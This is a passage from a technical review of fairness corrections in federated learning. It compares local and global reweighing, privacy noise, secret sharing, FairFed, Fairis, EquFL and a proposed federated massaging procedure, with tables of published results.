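| 0.4 | 10 | −2 ± 9 | −14 ± 26 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 5 ± 5 | −4 ± 4 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 5 points in women's favour, ± 7 | −20 ± 17 |

Abay and colleagues conclude that the method works with ε as low as 0.4. The results can't support such a precise limit, because they come from three runs and look better at 0.2 than at 0.4. The noise is too small to explain the wide spread at 0.4. The smallest cell, high-earning women, has about 1,400 training records, and an error of 10 records changes its weight by less than 1%. Differences between training runs seem a more likely cause. The noise is large enough to distort the weights seriously only at ε = 0.01.

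Anyone implementing the method would also need to correct the published formula for the weights, whose denominator contains one party's count instead of the sum over all parties. If a party had only one high-earning woman, the formula as published would give her as much weight as all the high-earning women in the data should have together.

### A test with one person per party

Pentyala and colleagues tested the harder case in which each party is one person, so that local reweighing can't work. In their advertising data, 109 people had each rated 300 advertisements, and the task was to predict which ones a person would like. The protected attribute was gender and ε was 1. The weights gave all four cells the same total, as in one of the alternatives to the standard formula. The results are again averages of three runs:

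| Training | Accuracy | \|1 − DI\| | Gap in true positive rates (points) | "Statistical parity" gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated, no correction | 85.04% | 1.654 | 8.9 | 0.018 |
| With DP-SGD, no correction | 85.21% | 6.606 | 7.0 | 0.023 |
| Reweighing, noise from each person | 83.52% | 0.260 | 3.6 | 0.032 |
| Reweighing, noise added once | 83.57% | 0.122 | 1.8 | 0.036 |
| Separate cut-offs for each group | 85.17% | 0.572 | 0.8 | 0.001 |

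DI here is the higher group's true positive rate divided by the lower group's, rather than the usual comparison of selection rates. A value of 1.654 in the table means one group's rate was about 2.7 times the other's. With secure reweighing, the higher rate was 1.12 times the lower one.

The ratio and the gap together suggest that the uncorrected model recognised only about 5% of the advertisements that one group liked and 14% of those that the other liked. Reweighing raised these rates to roughly 15% and 17%, but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

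The statistical parity gap doubled from 0.018 to 0.036. But the published formula counts only correct positive predictions, so it does not measure demographic parity. The test is evidence that secure reweighing can equalise true positive rates, but it does not show how selection rates change.

A second test, on film ratings by 75 people, was less favourable. DP-SGD without any correction had a |1 − DI| of 0.027, and reweighing raised it to 0.045. Whether each person added noise or it was added once made no difference in this test.

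Even in the advertising data, the version with noise from each person may have done worse because of randomised response rather than the Laplace noise. Each person reported their gender through randomised response, which gives a false answer with a known probability. In standard randomised response, that probability is 27% at ε = 1, and each false answer moves 240 training records into the wrong group. With 109 people and the same ε, the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of only about 15, in a training set of 26,160 records.

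### Why results for local reweighing differ

Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, compared local and global reweighing directly. They divided each dataset among five parties, varied how unevenly the groups were spread, and averaged 20 runs. Their global weights came from exact counts, without noise. The table shows the favoured group's true positive rate minus the other group's, in points:

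| Data and weights | Very uneven | Moderately uneven | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income by sex, no weights | 17.4 | 17.6 | 18.0 |
| Census income by sex, local weights | 6.5 | −1.7 | −1.4 |
| Census income by sex, global weights | 3.0 | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| COMPAS by race, no weights | 6.5 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| COMPAS by race, local weights | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| COMPAS by race, global weights | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.7 |

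On the census data, local weights worked about as well as global ones until the split became very uneven. On COMPAS, neither kind had much effect, even when the data was split evenly, so dividing the data can't be the main reason for the failure.

Global weights do not guarantee a fair model either. When Ezzeldin and colleagues gave two parties only women's records and the other three only men's, local reweighing had no effect, as expected, but global reweighing narrowed the gap in true positive rates by only 15%. The four totals are enough to calculate the right weights, but combining models trained on very different data can still produce a different result from training on pooled data.

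Local reweighing gave mixed results on data with real divisions. Ezzeldin and colleagues treated the 50 American states and Puerto Rico as 51 parties and predicted who earned more than $50,000. Local reweighing slightly increased the racial gap in true positive rates, from 6.2 points to 6.6. When the model predicted daily stress among hospital staff, with the data divided by job and shift, local reweighing reduced the gap between men and women from 19.9 points to 6.4. The hospital result is weak evidence, because there were only 1,560 records and the model was right just 57% of the time.

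Ezzeldin and colleagues attribute the result for the states to differences between them. The share of white people in the data ranges from 26% in Hawaii to 96% in Vermont. But they didn't report global reweighing on these data, so the features could also be the cause, as they may be on COMPAS.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also divided income data into 51 parties in *When the Server Steps In*. Reweighing reduced the disparity by sex from 9.3 points to 7.9 but increased the disparity by race from 20.8 to 22.3. This contrast fits the explanation based on differences between states, since racial composition varies much more from state to state than the ratio of men to women does.

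The choice of measure accounts for some of the other disagreements. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* tested local reweighing with ten parties and 20 repetitions. These are its results, in points, for parties with nearly the same mix of people:

| Data and protected attribute | Disparity, before and after | Gap in true positive rates, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Census income, race | 4.7 → 2.9 | 3.3 → 6.5 |
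| COMPAS, sex | 8.2 → 5.8 | 7.8 → 5.0 |
| Photos of celebrities, sex | 13.6 → 13.8 | 5.7 → 0.2 |

In the photos, the model identified whether someone was smiling with 92% accuracy. Reweighing made the true positive rates almost equal but did not change the disparity. Xi and Yu's result predicts this when the features reveal the label well.

On the census data, the disparity fell while the gap in true positive rates doubled. The paper reports only the size of each gap, so reweighing may have given the higher rate to the group that previously had the lower one. A study that measured only one of the two gaps would find success or failure depending on which it chose.

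The same paper proves that the overall gap is at most the largest gap within any party, plus a term for how much the parties' group ratios differ from the overall ratio. This limit soon becomes too loose to help. If women make up half of all the people but 60% of those in one party's data, that party's ratio of women to men is 1.5 instead of 1, and the limit allows an overall gap of 50 points even if no party has a gap of its own.

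### Parties that drop out or send false counts

Abay and colleagues consider global weights unsuitable for systems that parties join and leave during training, because the weights are correct only for the group of parties whose counts were used to calculate them. With secret sharing, the servers can finish the calculation even if a party goes offline after sending its pieces, but the weights will be wrong if that party then misses the training.

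Pentyala and colleagues suggest recalculating the weights after a certain number of rounds. This keeps the weights current but weakens the privacy guarantee, because the values of ε add up. Ten calculations at ε = 0.1 give the same overall guarantee as one at ε = 1. Recalculating only when many parties have changed would weaken it less.

Local weights don't depend on who else takes part, which makes them easier to use when parties come and go. It is less clear how many parties have to use them. Abay and colleagues saw a large improvement when only two of eight parties reweighed the census data, or one of five reweighed COMPAS. Ezzeldin and colleagues, who combined local reweighing with their own method, found that fairness got much worse as fewer parties reweighed. The parties in Abay and colleagues' test all had a similar mix of people, so a few may have been able to represent the rest.

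One party's false count can spoil the weights for everyone. Suppose the parties together have 500 women, 200 of them hired, and 500 men, 400 of them hired. If one party adds 200 imaginary hired women to its count, the weights are based on a hiring rate for women of 57% instead of 40%. After reweighing, the real records still have a gap of 17 points between the hiring rates of men and women.

Secret sharing makes such a lie harder to notice, because nobody sees the party's count. The versions of PrivFairFL that protect against cheating detect servers that break the rules, but not false inputs from a party. The servers could limit the damage by checking the pieces without revealing them. For a phone with one record, they would check that the four counts are three zeros and a one. The phone could still report the wrong cell, but that could change two totals by no more than one each.

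### Methods that leave the training data alone

Some newer methods change how the server combines the parties' models. Ezzeldin and colleagues' own method, FairFed, gives more influence to parties whose gap in true positive rates is close to the overall gap. Combined with local reweighing, it reduced the gap in the very uneven census data to 1.7 points, compared with 3.0 for global reweighing. The parties still have to share some counts, because calculating the overall gap requires the total number of positive records in each group.

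Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, show that a malicious party can exploit FairFed by matching the overall gap, which lets it keep its influence while it makes the model less fair. Their alternative sets each party's influence in proportion to

η − (size of its own gap in true positive rates)

where η is slightly above 1. With η = 1.01 and gaps of 10, 10 and 60 points, the three parties get 41%, 41% and 18% of the influence. A more biased party always gets less, but only if it reports its gap honestly, and the method can't check this.

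Local gaps can also be misleading when every party is honest. Trivedi and colleagues give a computer-checked example in which no party has a gap but the combined data has a gap of 98 points. Every party would get the same influence, so the method would correct nothing. In their tests on ordinary uneven data, without an attacker, no way of combining the models was consistently the fairest.

Yu and colleagues' 2026 method, EquFL, needs no counts from the parties. The server saves the combined models from the first part of training and constructs artificial records that would have produced similar changes in the model. In later rounds, it uses these records to calculate a correction that makes the model fairer. On the income data, EquFL reduced the disparity by sex from 9.3 points to 2.7, far more than reweighing did. It also lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 70.4%, while reweighing lowered it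 to 73.9%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that storing the models may raise privacy concerns.

Another option is to adjust the cut-offs of the finished model. In 2025, Zhou and Goel proposed that each party adjust its own. Pentyala and colleagues instead use secret sharing to find one cut-off per group for all parties. In the advertising test, this kept accuracy at 85.17% and reduced the gap in true positive rates to less than a percentage point. But it took between two hours and 14 days, because the servers had to process every record at each of 1,001 possible cut-offs. The finished system also needs each person's group as an input.

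If the parties don't trust any group of servers, each phone can randomise its own data before sending it. At ε = 1, a phone with one record would report its true cell 47.5% of the time and each of the other three 17.5% of the time. The server can correct for this on average:

estimated share of a cell = (reported share − 0.175) / 0.3

The estimate is accurate only with very many phones. In the census data, high-earning women make up 3.6% of people. With a million phones, the estimated count for this cell has a standard deviation of about 1,300, compared with a true count of 36,000. With 10,000 phones, the standard deviation is about 130 for a true count of 360, which is too large for a reliable weight.

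### Massaging across several parties

None of the federated experiments above tested massaging, but the same tools could make it possible. The parties have to find the right people to relabel without showing anyone their lists:

1. The parties add up their four counts through secret sharing, and the servers calculate M, the number of labels to change in each list.
2. The parties train a ranker together by federated learning, on the original labels.
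3. Each party uses the ranker to score its own promotion and demotion candidates.
4. The servers look for the score that exactly M promotion candidates reach. They propose a cut-off, each party counts its candidates above it, and the servers add up the counts. If the total is too high they raise the cut-off, and if it is too low they lower it.
5. They find the cut-off for demotion in the same way.
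6. Each party relabels its own candidates on the far side of the cut-offs, and the parties train the final classifier.

With the ten job applicants divided between two offices, M is 1. No rejected woman scores above 50%, but one scores above 25%, so the first search ends at 25%. No hired man scores below 50%, but one scores below 75%, so the second search ends at 75%. The offices relabel applicants 7 and 4, the same two as with pooled data, instead of the four they relabelled when working separately.

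Ten proposals find a cut-off to within 0.001 if each one halves the remaining range. Pentyala and colleagues' search for fair cut-offs shows that servers can do this kind of counting on shared data. Massaging would need much less computing, because each party can count its own candidates and send only the total.

Privacy is harder to ensure than with reweighing. Every answer about the same candidates uses up part of the privacy budget. If a search with a total budget of ε = 1 takes ten answers, each gets 0.1, and its noise has a standard deviation of 14. That hardly matters when M is 2,106, as in the census data, but it makes the search useless when M is 20. The servers could keep the intermediate answers secret and publish only the final cut-offs, but they would still have to blur these, because an exact cut-off can match one person's score.

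The ranker shouldn't score the records it was trained on, so the parties would have to divide their data into folds and train several rankers, each of which takes a full round of federated training. If the parties' data differ a lot, the shared ranker may also give scores that are too high at one party and too low at another. One party would then relabel too many people and another too few, even though the total was exactly M.

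Preferential sampling could work the same way, with a cut-off for each of the four cells. For a cell that has to more than double, such as high-earning women in the census data, each party would first copy all its records in the cell and then use the cut-off to decide which ones to copy again.
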